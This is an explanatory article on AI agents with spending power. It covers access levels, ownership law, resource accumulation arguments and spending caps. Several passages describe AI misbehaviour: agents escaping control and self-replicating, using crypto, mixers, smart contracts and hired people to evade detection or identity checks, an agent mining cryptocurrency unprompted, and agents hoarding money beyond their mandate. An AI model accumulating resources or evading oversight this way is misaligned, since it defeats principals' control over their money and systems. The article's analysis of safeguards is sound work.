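# AI agents with money of their own: spending power, the risk of accumulation, and the case for caps

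## What it means for an AI agent to hold money

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as making payments, without a person approving each step. Most of today's agents run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, and operate other software, such as a browser, an email account or a bank's website. Companies have begun to give them access to money. Some agents pay with a customer's card or bank login, some hold cryptocurrency, and some trade or run small businesses.

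Lawmakers and researchers disagree about what rules should apply when AI agents hold money. Some think ordinary payment controls are enough, while others want to register, cap and audit agents' accounts. Others would bar AI systems from owning anything, or let them own property under legal duties. Part of the difficulty is that people say an agent "has" money to describe quite different arrangements.

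An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its mandate is what the principal has authorised it to do, including how much it may spend and on what. For example, the owner of a small online tea shop might tell an agent to watch the inventory, reorder from four approved suppliers when something runs low, and spend no more than $2,000 a month. The owner is the principal, and those instructions are the mandate.

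*SoK*, a review by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) of the security of agents that buy and trade, defines an autonomous financial agent by four features. The agent keeps assets or means of payment at its disposal over time, plans and executes transactions independently, needs no human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as payment networks, exchanges and other agents. The definition excludes a tool that waits for a human to press "confirm", a trading bot that follows fixed rules, and a chatbot that gives financial advice but cannot act on it. It does not require the agent to own the money, so a borrowed card number counts as a means of payment.

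The same review grades agents by how closely people supervise them. An advisory agent (level 0) only makes recommendations. A supervised agent (level 1) carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and humans decide the exceptions. A delegated agent (level 2) handles a broad range of transactions under a policy that humans check periodically. A fully autonomous agent (level 3) has only high-level goals and constraints from its principal. Supervision is separate from access, though. The tea shop's owner could give the agent her own card and never look at the statement, or give it a separate account and check every order.

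### Control and legal title

Control is the practical power to move an asset, while legal title is ownership that a court recognises. An employee with a company card has control without title, and an agent that spends its principal's money is in much the same position. This arrangement is usually called delegated spending. A third party, such as a bank, may also have the power to stop a payment, even though it neither owns the money nor chose to spend it.

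Access to money comes in six levels, from the least to the most:

| Level of access | Control | Legal title | Who can stop a payment | In use in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Principal | Principal | Principal, bank | Yes |
| Principal's own login or card | Principal and agent | Principal | Principal, bank, card network | Yes |
| Separate account or wallet in the principal's name | Agent, up to the balance; principal can step in | Principal | Principal, bank or wallet company | Yes |
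| Wallet whose keys only the agent holds | Agent | Principal, probably | Whoever runs the agent's servers, before it pays; a stablecoin issuer, by freezing tokens | Yes, in crypto |
| Company the agent runs | Agent, day to day | The company | The company's bank; human directors, if any | With humans legally in charge |
| Ownership by the AI itself | AI | AI | Bank or court | No |

### Accounts in the principal's name

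With read-only access, the agent can see the shop's bank balance, sales and old invoices but cannot move any money. It works out that the Assam tea will run out in nine days and drafts an order. The owner makes the payment herself, so the worst the agent can do is give her bad advice about the money.

The owner may tire of this and give the agent her own card number or banking password. Several special payment products now exist, but she doesn't need one for this. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the academic consortium IC3, describes models that operate a browser or a whole computer through the same screens a person uses, so an agent can use a supplier's checkout page. The money still belongs to the owner. She can cancel the card, and the bank can refuse the payment, freeze the account or, often, reverse the transaction.

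This arrangement is weak because the agent can access any money she can. Her $2,000 limit exists only in the agent's instructions, so an order for $9,000 of Darjeeling will go through unless the bank or card has its own limit.

It is also unclear whether an account holder may let an agent use her login at all. *Delegation Rights*, a 2026 paper on property rules for agents, calls this the "delegation gap". The paper attributes the gap to the fact that the agent is not an ordinary user, yet gets its authority from the account holder rather than from its own agreement with the platform. Existing digital rights, such as the right to take one's data elsewhere, do not settle whether an account holder may have a machine exercise the rights she already has. A supplier could plausibly treat the agent's order either as hers or as a breach of the supplier's terms of use.

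A more cautious owner opens a second account in the shop's name and pays $2,000 into it each month. The agent controls only that account. The money still belongs to the shop, the bank can still intervene, and the owner can empty the account whenever she likes. Assuming the bank allows no overdraft, the agent can now lose no more than the balance, even if it misreads its instructions.

### Wallets, stablecoins and keys

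A separate account works differently in cryptocurrency, which exists as entries on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and jointly update. Each entry assigns an amount to an address. Whoever has the matching private key, a secret number, can sign a message that moves the amount to another address. A wallet is the software that holds the keys. Allen and colleagues explain that to "own" a bitcoin in this technical sense is only to be the recipient in a correctly signed message on the Bitcoin ledger. The ledger does not list legal names.

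Agents that pay in crypto mostly use stablecoins, because Bitcoin's price moves too much to make it convenient for everyday purchases. A stablecoin is a token that its issuer pegs to the US dollar and backs with reserves at large banks. The best-known are USDC, from Circle, and USDT, from Tether. Both companies can freeze tokens, and do so in response to sanctions requests.

If an exchange or similar company keeps the keys on the owner's behalf (a custodial wallet), it can refuse to sign a transaction, much as a bank can refuse a transfer. If the owner keeps a copy of the keys herself, she can move the remaining money out of the agent's reach, but she cannot reverse a payment that has gone through. Marino and Juels (2025) stress this difference from conventional finance, where institutions can monitor, halt and often reverse transactions, in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and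 Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*. Their example is an agent named Lobstar Wilde, which set out to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000.

Giving an agent sole control of its keys is hard on an ordinary server, because whoever administers the machine can usually read what is on it. Trusted execution environments address this by keeping code and secrets in a sealed-off area of the processor, hidden even from the machine's operator. Marino and Juels describe a partnership that already lets developers deploy agents built with ElizaOS, a toolkit for crypto agents, on Oasis, a blockchain network made up of such hardware. But Allen and colleagues note that users have to trust the manufacturer not to have kept a copy of the chip's secret key, and attackers may still find flaws in the hardware.

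Suppose the tea agent works this way and pays its suppliers in USDC. If the owner dislikes an order, she can do little except ask the supplier for a refund. Circle has the technical power to freeze the tokens, but it has no relationship with the shop and is unlikely to use that power because a customer regrets a purchase. An exchange might hold the money when the supplier tries to convert it to dollars. If the agent's hardware fails and there is no backup of the keys, nobody can move the unspent balance.

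She probably still owns that balance, because she paid it in for the shop's purposes and gave it to nobody, and the agent cannot own it. Proving this could be awkward, because under some laws, whoever controls an asset is now presumed to own it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes one example, the Digital Assets (Scotland) Act 2026, under which the person able to initiate a transfer of a digital asset is presumed to own it unless someone with a better claim rebuts the presumption. When only a piece of software can sign, no person obviously fits that description. We can only guess how a Scottish judge would handle this. The court might treat the agent as her instrument and presume that she owns the money. Otherwise she would have to show from bank records and invoices that it was hers.

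### A wallet and a power switch

Sellers of wallets for agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous by letting it earn, spend and "survive" on its own. Allen and colleagues list this claim among the field's misconceptions. They distinguish "intelligence autonomy", the ability to act on one's own perception and learning instead of following fixed rules, from "execution autonomy", which is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. A wallet provides neither, because it doesn't make the agent more intelligent, and whoever runs the agent's servers can still shut them down. It does automate payments, so that a human doesn't have to approve each one, but conventional banks and card networks can do that too.

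This is plainly right for the tea shop, since an agent with $2,000 in USDC but no server can't buy tea. The argument is also somewhat more credible coming from IC3 researchers, who have no obvious motive to downplay wallets because crypto companies help fund IC3.

But the argument assumes that somebody can find the servers and is willing to switch them off. The survey describes as a serious possibility "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down, either because a person built them to persist or because they escaped their confines and copied themselves elsewhere. In tests that the survey cites, models managed many of the component tasks, such as renting machines from cloud providers, but not the whole job of copying themselves onto outside infrastructure. Identity checks were a particular obstacle. These results are only moderately reassuring because they go out of date quickly.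 According to the survey, the length of task that leading agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of acceleration.

Ari Juels, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, worked on both the survey and the paper with Marino. In the paper, he and Marino are more alarmed, and would count mere access to crypto as a dangerous capability because crypto converts so easily into other resources. The two positions are compatible. A wallet does not keep an agent running, but an agent that had escaped its operators' control would need some way to pay for computing power, and a wallet would be convenient for that.

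### Companies that an agent runs

A company has legal personhood, which means it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. An agent that runs a company therefore controls assets that the company owns. The tea shop's owner can set up a version of this today by incorporating the shop, staying on as director, and leaving the agent to choose suppliers, set prices and pay bills. The company owns the tea, and she or the company's bank can block a payment.

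According to *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), an AI cannot set up a corporation under existing rules without legal persons to oversee its management, though it might in theory create a limited liability company with no members.

Delaware, the leading US state for incorporation, has drafted a bill that would go further. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Fasken, describes the proposed "Artificial Intelligence Company", which an AI agent would manage and which would need no directors, executives or employees. The company would own property, sign contracts and litigate in its own name. It would still need a member, roughly an equity owner, which could be a human or another company. The member would provide the capital and have limited liability, unless it left the company short of capital or used it for fraud or a wilful breach of law. The bill is not law,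 and the legislature returns to it in January 2027.

Press accounts have blurred who would own the assets in an AI-run company. WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* says the agent itself could own assets. Fasken says the company would own them and the agent would direct their use. If the tea shop's owner became the member of such a company, she would have an investment in a tea business whose manager places orders without asking her.

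### Ownership by the AI itself

No legal system appears to recognise an AI system as an owner of property in 2026, though the evidence is indirect. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, argues for treating agents as economic peers of humans, and so has good reason to cite any legal precedent for ownership. Yet Xu concedes that agents today cannot own assets and depend on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the keys. Xu adds that even agents that operate through shell companies or trusts rely on human directors or beneficiaries.

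The boldest national proposal would not let an AI own assets either. Argentina's government has sent its Senate a bill for "automated companies" that could operate without employees. Experts told the news agency EFE that the bill is unprecedented anywhere in the world. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains that the company would hold the rights, obligations and assets, and that a program such as ChatGPT would gain no legal personality. EFE's report, *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, by Pessarini, describes the bill as granting legal personality to AI, which seems to overstate it. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. In late October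 the bill was still a proposal.

An Oklahoma bill would prohibit AI from having personhood, and similar measures have passed or are pending in states including Idaho, Utah and Missouri, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026).

If some country did take the step, the tea shop's owner would no longer be a principal in any useful sense. The agent would buy the tea with its own money and own it, and she would be its customer. A bank could still block the agent's payments and a court could still order it to pay its debts, as with any other owner, but she could no longer stop a payment on the grounds that the money was hers.

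## Why an agent might gather more than its task needs

An agent may come to control more money than its principal intended, regardless of who legally owns it. Resource accumulation means growth in the money, computing power or other assets under an agent's control beyond what its mandate requires. The tea shop's agent has accumulated resources in this sense if it has built up $60,000 in a wallet that the owner never looks at, even though the money still belongs to the shop. Holding $2,000 for next month's orders would not count.

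The argument that agents will tend to accumulate resources has five premises:

1. More resources help with most goals.
2. Some agents pursue open-ended goals over long periods.
3. Money converts into computing power, copies of the agent, hired people and influence.
4. Early gains make later gains easier.
5. The people in charge may not notice in time.

Researchers made the core of this argument long before agents could pay for anything, and they were mostly thinking of hypothetical machines far more intelligent than any human. It is unclear how much of it applies to today's agents that can spend money.

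### From "useful" to "sought"

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them, including a drive to acquire resources. The published version, Omohundro (2008), opens with a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers take special precautions, he claims, it will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. More computing power lets a chess program examine more positions, so the robot has a reason to acquire resources even if it has no interest in wealth.

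The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file tax returns without having a drive to do so, because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they care about.

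*Instrumental Convergence*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on the dangers of superintelligence, offers a simpler analogy. Drivers have many destinations, but almost all of them have to stop for fuel. The analogy is good, but it doesn't extend to open-ended accumulation, since drivers stop filling up when the tank is full.

Several philosophers think the thesis conflates two claims. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts that resources might well be useful to a superintelligence, but denies that it will therefore pursue them. Being a billionaire might be useful to Gallow too, but Gallow won't try to become one, because the attempt would take more time than the wealth is worth and would probably fail. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on the time and resources required, the chance of success and the alternatives, as well as on how useful it would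 be.

One reply is that a very capable machine can get money with little effort. Gallow answers that a drawback is simply something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes that getting money has only small drawbacks has already assumed something about the agent's desires. This objection is fair when the agent is an unknown superintelligence, but it is less troubling for a purchasing agent, whose drawbacks we can mostly list: server time, transaction fees, and the chance that the owner finds out and switches it off.

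Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also argues that even if many agents pursue power, it does not follow that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, which the argument for catastrophe requires. For example, money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

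Thorstad argues against predictions of catastrophe, which mostly leaves open the more modest worry that an agent's accumulation will cause trouble for its owner. He admits that he hopes for his monthly pay. An agent that sought money no more keenly than that would still exceed its mandate if it took the money from its principal's account.

There is also some dispute about what "useful" means. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and questions whether existing accounts can support the dangerous version of the thesis. This seems a minor problem for money, since it is fairly clear how $500 promotes the goal of buying $500 worth of tea.

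### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to replace the intuition with a proof. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, which is the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and reward. The model has a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between states, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy can beat.

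They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an optimal agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which is subtracted because the agent cannot change it. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher γ means the agent cares more about the future. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

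If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a shutdown state has power 1/2, the average reward of that state. An agent that can choose the better of two states has power 2/3, the average of the higher of two random draws. With ten states to choose from, its power is 10/11, and with a hundred it is 100/101. Power keeps rising with the number of options, but very slowly after the first few. The eleventh option adds less than 0.01 to the agent's power, so a fairly small drawback would outweigh it.

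In the theorems, "most" reward functions means most of the ways to shuffle the same rewards among the possible states. Suppose an agent can end up permanently switched off or in one of two other states, which it can reach only by staying on. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three states in six orders. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of those orders, and one of the other states has it in the remaining four. With a hundred states that require staying on, being switched off would have the highest reward in only one of every 101 orders.

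More generally, suppose one choice leads to a set of possible futures that contains a copy of the set the second choice leads to. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its shuffles favour the first choice as favour the second. The proof requires some conditions on which states the agent can reach from which others. A related theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over the very long run. Their optimal policies tend to avoid any single dead end, and models often represent shutdown as a dead end.

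Money hardly appears in the proofs. Turner and colleagues mention "money is power" to illustrate the definition. Near the end they conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. This claim matters most for an agent with a bank account.

The theorems also concern optimal policies, while a language model that pays a tea shop's invoices is a trained system with habits, gaps and mistakes. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe everything, but they expect their main conclusions to generalise.

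A deeper problem is that the theorems weight every shuffle equally. Turner and colleagues concede that some reward functions are more likely than others and that designers usually try to pick good ones. Thorstad illustrates the problem with an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. A shuffled version of him would have those values swapped, but it isn't by luck that he prefers to help her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would increase the number of shuffles that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

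He also shows that counting states can give silly answers. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland now has the most options, so the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either telling agents about Dreamland would make them safe, or a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do. Bank balances raise the same difficulty. An agent can divide $10,000 among ten accounts in a great many ways, but if it only wants to buy tea, it gains nothing from most of them.

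Gallow uses a different model, with less alarming results. He imagines a superintelligence whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a one-off decision between any two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either. The result changes when the agent makes a sequence of decisions. Suppose it sees a new prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With five prizes, the first is the best only one time in five, so the agent will usually wait. Gallow therefore finds a bias towards choices that leave more options for later.

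He denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival or resources. An agent with this bias might prefer repeated rounds of Russian roulette to a safe option that ends the game, since each round it survives brings another decision. But he allows that the two can overlap in some cases, and holding on to money looks like one of them. An agent that must either spend its leftover $500 today or keep it is in much the same position as the agent with the prizes. The result for one-off decisions has little bearing on money, because people mostly value money for what they can do with it later.

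So the formal work gives some reason to think that an agent with an arbitrary goal would rather keep money than give it up. It is much less informative about an agent whose goal somebody chose and whose developers trained it to follow instructions.

### One flight, or the best possible return

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy one flight to Lisbon for under $400. The agent has no use for more than $400, and once it has the ticket, it has no use for money at all. Gallow describes a similar case, in which a superintelligence wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources on the way would be irrational, because it would delay the milk.

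Bostrom argues that even an agent with a limited goal can have a use for extra resources. Suppose an agent wants to make exactly 32 paperclips and always takes the action with the best expected result. It can never be completely certain that it has made 32, so after finishing it could use extra resources to count them again. Each recount is worth less than the last, but if recounting has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it never stops. A flight agent built this way would check the Lisbon booking forever and would have some use for more servers to do it.

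However, Bostrom's argument requires that the agent face no relevant cost, and present-day agents do face one, because somebody pays for the computing time behind every check. Developers also don't have to build agents that keep checking to gain the last billionth of certainty. The customer can say that the job is over when the airline sends a confirmation.

When an investor tells an agent to maximise a fund's return, by contrast, no balance is large enough to finish the job. The agent may also run for years, which gives its profits time to compound and makes it worthwhile to accept costs now for larger gains later. The investor asked for the fund to grow, so that growth is within the agent's mandate. The agent would be accumulating beyond its mandate if it obstructed withdrawals, borrowed more than the investor allowed, or spent the fund's money on servers to keep itself running.

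How much money an agent running a fund tries to gather can depend on how its instruction is worded. An agent told to maximise the fund's total value in dollars has a reason to attract as much money as it can. If the goal is percentage return instead, the agent may do better with a small fund, because good opportunities run out, and it might even turn new money away.

The tea shop falls somewhere between the flight and the fund. Its agent works indefinitely, but the shop can sell only so much tea. The agent has a sensible reason to hold back a few hundred dollars in case Assam gets more expensive, but no obvious reason to hold back $60,000.

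### What an agent could buy with the money

Money matters more because an agent can spend it on things its task doesn't require. Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency in particular is a shortcut to many objectives, since an agent can use it to raise capital, buy goods and services, and hire people. They expect agents to seek it if they have found an unintended way to score well on their assigned objective or have picked up a subgoal of gathering resources. They also point out that tests of whether a model could copy itself onto new machines already include setting up a Bitcoin wallet.

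An agent's most direct purchases are computing power and copies of itself. If a copy of the tea agent costs $300 a month to run, $10,000 will keep one copy going for nearly three years, or 33 copies for a month. The value of extra copies depends on the work available. They would be a hindrance in ordering tea for one shop, but they might find more badly priced assets than a single agent would.

Hired people can do things that software can't easily do, such as collecting a parcel, signing a lease or passing an identity check. Help with identity checks could matter a good deal, since they were among the obstacles that stopped models from copying themselves in tests the IC3 survey described. Money can also pay for advertising, lobbying and donations, but it is less certain to buy influence, because many companies and rich people compete for the same attention and can easily outspend an agent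 with $10,000.

Still, crypto probably doesn't convert into other resources quite as easily as Marino and Juels suggest. Sellers can refuse a customer, and many want a name and address before they rent out a server.

People who cite Bostrom often leave out his qualifications. He argues that a superintelligence without rivals would have reason to gather resources without limit, partly because mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything. But he adds that gathering more may not be worth the investment for agents that lack the technology to do it easily, or for agents that compete with others of similar strength. Every agent that now has a debit card lacks that technology and has such competitors.

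### Whether growth feeds on itself

Investment returns compound, so an agent that spends nothing could in principle turn a modest sum into a very large one. The table shows what happens to $10,000 under three assumptions about returns, with no fees, taxes or withdrawals.

| | 7% a year | 5% a month | 5% a month up to $100,000, then 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | $10,700 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
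| After 5 years | $14,000 | $187,000 | $107,000 |
| After 10 years | $19,700 | $3.5 million | $151,000 |
| After 20 years | $38,700 | $1.2 billion | $297,000 |

The first two columns differ so much because 5% a month is about 80% a year. At that rate the balance doubles in fourteen months, compared with ten years at 7% a year. After thirty years at 5% a month the agent would have about $425 billion, which is reason to doubt the assumption that it could keep earning that much.

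High returns on a small sum usually can't be earned on a large one. Suppose the tea agent notices that one wholesaler sells Darjeeling for less than another will pay. With $10,000, it can buy a few chests and resell them at a profit. With $3 million, it would have to buy more Darjeeling than the cheaper wholesaler has, and its orders would push the price up until the profit disappeared. The same happens in financial markets, where a large buyer drives up the price it pays and other traders copy whatever works. In the last column, the agent earns the same return as in the middle column until it reaches $100,000, which takes almost four years. After that it earns an ordinary return, and it ends the decade with less than a twentieth of what it has in the middle column.

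The danger from compounding therefore depends mainly on whether high returns last as the sum grows. A single large gain is poor evidence either way. Marino and Juels mention an agent called Terminal of Truths, whose promotion of a joke cryptocurrency raised the value of its holding above $1 million, but an agent can't count on repeating such a gain regularly.

Running costs also matter at this scale. At 7% a year, $10,000 earns about $57 in its first month. If the agent has to pay $100 a month for its servers, the balance runs out after about twelve years.

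Early gains could help an agent in ways besides compounding. With a larger balance, it can buy better data and more computing power, and survive a run of losses that would have wiped out a smaller balance. An agent also has no children to raise or retirement to pay for, so it could reinvest everything for as long as someone keeps it running. Still, if everyone earned the same return and reinvested all of it, each owner's share of the total would stay the same. To increase its share, an agent must earn a higher return than others or spend a smaller part of what it earns. Spending less is much easier to imagine than earning more, but it works slowly.

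### Whether anyone notices

Slow growth gives the owner plenty of time to react if she checks the account. A yearly check is enough when the balance grows 7% a year. At 5% a month, the balance would grow 80% between yearly checks, but a monthly check would catch the growth early.

Marino and Juels argue that crypto makes such checks less dependable. Blockchains don't list names, so it can be hard to tell whether a person or an agent made a transaction. Mixers, which pool many users' coins, help hide where money came from. Smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain that can hold and send crypto on their own, usually keep running unchanged even against their creator's wishes. If an agent moved its balance into one, there might be no practical way to get it back.

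Most of the evidence for this comes from human criminals, and it is mixed. Anyone can see the amounts and addresses in most blockchain transactions, so an owner who knows her agent's address can watch it more closely than she could watch an employee's bank account. Exchanges that turn crypto into dollars often check identities, though Marino and Juels note that users can seek out exchanges with weak checks. An agent is harder to watch if it has addresses its owner doesn't know about.

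### Three routes to a large balance

An agent might gather money because it has its own aims, because its instructions have no stopping point, or because its owner has lost track of it.

An agent would accumulate money out of its own aims only if training had given it a goal that its developers did not intend. This has happened in simple systems. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it also learned to value the keys themselves. When they put it somewhere with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Money could take the place of the keys, since an agent trained on business tasks will usually have more money when things go well.

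Thorstad thinks that language models are much less likely to make such a mistake, because they have been trained on enough text to learn what keys are for. He asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, whether it would gather keys and leave the chests shut, and it explained why that would be a poor strategy. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may be a bad guide to what it does during a long task with real tools. Marino and Juels cite an agent at Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency without anyone telling it to.

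An agent with ordinary aims may keep accumulating money if its instructions set no stopping point. Marino and Juels imagine an owner who tells an agent to grow its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme through a smart contract. The owner did ask for growth, but the method and the lack of any limit are the problems. A target, an end date or a list of permitted investments would prevent much of this behavior. But the investor in the fund may not want a target or an end date, since the whole purpose of the fund is to keep growing.

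An owner can lose track of an agent's money even when the agent is well trained and its instructions are careful. Suppose the tea shop's owner pays $2,000 into the agent's wallet every month by standing order. The agent spends $1,500 on tea, as the shop requires, and leaves the other $500 in the wallet. It never makes an investment or breaks a rule. After ten years the wallet holds $60,000, about three times what $10,000 would have grown to at 7% a year.

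## The view that ordinary payment controls are enough

Payment firms, wallet providers and people who want banks to admit customers' agents mostly think that the controls on cards and bank accounts can handle agents too, with some adaptation. A payments company would see little new in the tea shop's forgotten $60,000. The owner put too much money into an account and didn't read the statements, and businesses made the same mistakes long before AI.

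Supporters of this view argue that an agent with delegated spending power owns nothing, so there is no new kind of owner to regulate. They see the agent as a tool, or at most something like an employee with a company card, and for decades companies have given cards to people they didn't fully trust. The card issuer sets a monthly limit, declines purchases at the wrong kinds of shop and sends a statement that the finance department reads. A $500 monthly limit caps the employer's loss at about $500 a month, whether or not the employee is honest.

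This makes much of the argument about agents' motives unnecessary, because the bank declines the payment whether the agent has picked up a strange goal, misread an invoice, or been deceived by a fraudster. It is also hard to justify making the tea shop's owner register her agent and pay for an audit if the most the shop can lose is $2,000.

In a post quoted by Blaze Media (2026), the investor David Sacks argued in the autumn of 2026 that banks should support agents that customers direct. He wrote that most of the activity that had alarmed the banks was customers sharing their logins so that agents could act for them, which might break a bank's terms but was not a cyberattack. He gave the example of American Express, which customers can connect to Muse, Meta's personal assistant, and then limit or disconnect. But he also called read-only access a sensible interim step, and put full access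 with the customer's own password in a different category of risk.

### One order of tea, step by step

In September 2025, with the backing of dozens of payment and technology companies, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, a set of open rules for purchases by agents. Its main feature is a signed digital record of what the user allowed, which Google calls a mandate.

Suppose the tea shop's owner needs Assam and doesn't want to be around when her agent buys it. Under the 2025 version of the protocol, a card purchase would go roughly as follows:

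1. **Authorisation.** The owner tells the agent to buy 20 kilograms of Assam from any of her four suppliers, for no more than $500, before Friday. Her phone shows her these terms and she approves them.
2. **The signed record.** The phone signs the terms with a private key that the agent cannot use. Anyone with the matching public key can now confirm that she approved those terms and that nobody has altered them.
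3. **The offer.** The agent finds a supplier that will sell 20 kilograms for $460. The supplier signs the contents and price of the basket. If the owner were present, she would sign the basket too. In her absence her earlier approval takes its place, though a cautious supplier can insist on asking her.
4. **The limit check.** The supplier's payment company sends the charge through the card network to the owner's bank, with a note that an agent made the purchase and that no human was present. The bank checks the card's limits, the available credit and the signs of fraud, then approves or declines.
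5. **Settlement.** The bank holds $460 of the owner's credit and pays the supplier's bank through the network, usually within a few days.
6. **Dispute.** If the tea never arrives, the owner can ask her bank to reverse the charge. The supplier can answer with the signed records. If the basket came to $900, those records show that the agent went beyond her terms.

The signatures are most useful in the last step, because without them the owner, the supplier and the agent's developer could each give a different account of what she had asked for. They are less useful if her request was vague. If she gave the agent permission to buy "good tea for under $500" and it spent $499 on stale tea, the purchase would still match the record.

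Card companies have built similar limits into the card number. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced products that give an agent a substitute number, which only that agent can use and only within conditions the customer sets. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released that September, uses a payment token that works at one seller up to a maximum amount. Such a token is worth much less to a thief than a card number.

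None of this applies to an agent that types the owner's ordinary card number into a checkout page. Sellers also have to cooperate, and several large ones have refused. Amazon has put technical blocks on Muse, and Delta and Yelp have shut out agents too, according to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), a legal update for banks.

### Why the limit belongs outside the agent

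Fireblocks, a company that looks after crypto keys for businesses, provides an agent that pays through x402. This protocol lets websites charge software for data or services, often in very small amounts of stablecoin. Fireblocks warns customers in its documentation that the agent has no spending limit in its own code. If the agent's account, which Fireblocks calls a vault, has money in it and no outside rule forbids the payment, the agent pays whatever the seller quotes.

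The agent never holds the private keys. When a seller's server replies with a price, the agent picks a token in its vault and asks Fireblocks to sign the payment. Fireblocks checks the request against rules the customer wrote and signs only if it passes. The seller's payment service then submits the signed payment to the blockchain and pays the network fee.

The customer can cap each payment (Fireblocks suggests 1 USDC or less for small x402 purchases), cap the total per hour or day, restrict payments to a list of recipients, and require a person to approve large payments on a phone. Fireblocks also recommends that two people approve any change to these rules.

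An instruction such as "spend no more than $2,000 a month" is much weaker because it is only text. The model reads it along with everything else it is given, which may include a web page where a fraudster has planted instructions. It can misread the limit, lose track of what it has spent, or accept a bad reason for an exception. A Fireblocks rule runs on a different computer and applies whatever the model concludes. According to Fireblocks, the rules hold even if an attacker takes over the agent's machine. They would block the $9,000 Darjeeling order that would go through on the owner's own card.

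The limits work best together. Suppose the owner puts $500 into the vault every Monday and caps spending at $100 a day. A thief who takes control of the agent on Monday morning can get $100 that day and $500 by the end of the week, if nobody notices. With a cap of $1 per payment and no daily cap, the thief could take all $500 in 500 payments, which software can make very quickly.

But these rules can check only details such as the amount, token and recipient, not whether the shop needs more Assam. An agent can therefore buy far too much of it in small orders from an approved supplier without breaking them. The shop also can't dispute these payments as it could a card charge, and Fireblocks warns that a badly written rule, an overfilled vault or too broad a list of recipients can lose money permanently.

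Fireblocks compares its system to a set of corporate cards, each with its own limit and spending record. The comparison is fair for the limits, but an employee who abuses a company card can lose a job or go to prison, which deters a lot of abuse that the limit would allow. An agent faces nothing similar, so preventing abuse depends more on the limits than it does with employees. An agent can also make a thousand purchases before anyone reads a statement.

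### The banks' restrictions in October 2026

Several large American banks decided in October that they did not want outside agents logging in to customers' accounts. The immediate trigger seems to have been the launch of Muse a few weeks earlier. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced his bank's position on an earnings call on 13 October, and others followed within days. Their policies differ more than the headlines suggested:

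| Firm | Response to an outside agent that logs in as the customer | Read-only access |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Forbids it | Yes, through services such as Plaid |
| Citi | Forbids it | Limited, through approved providers |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks it | In development |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks it, according to unnamed sources | Unclear |
| Bank of America | Restricts it | Unclear |
| Wells Fargo | Permits it at the customer's risk, but may block particular tools | Yes |

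Read-only access usually goes through open banking, in which the customer lets an app fetch balances and transactions from the bank. Budgeting apps already work this way.

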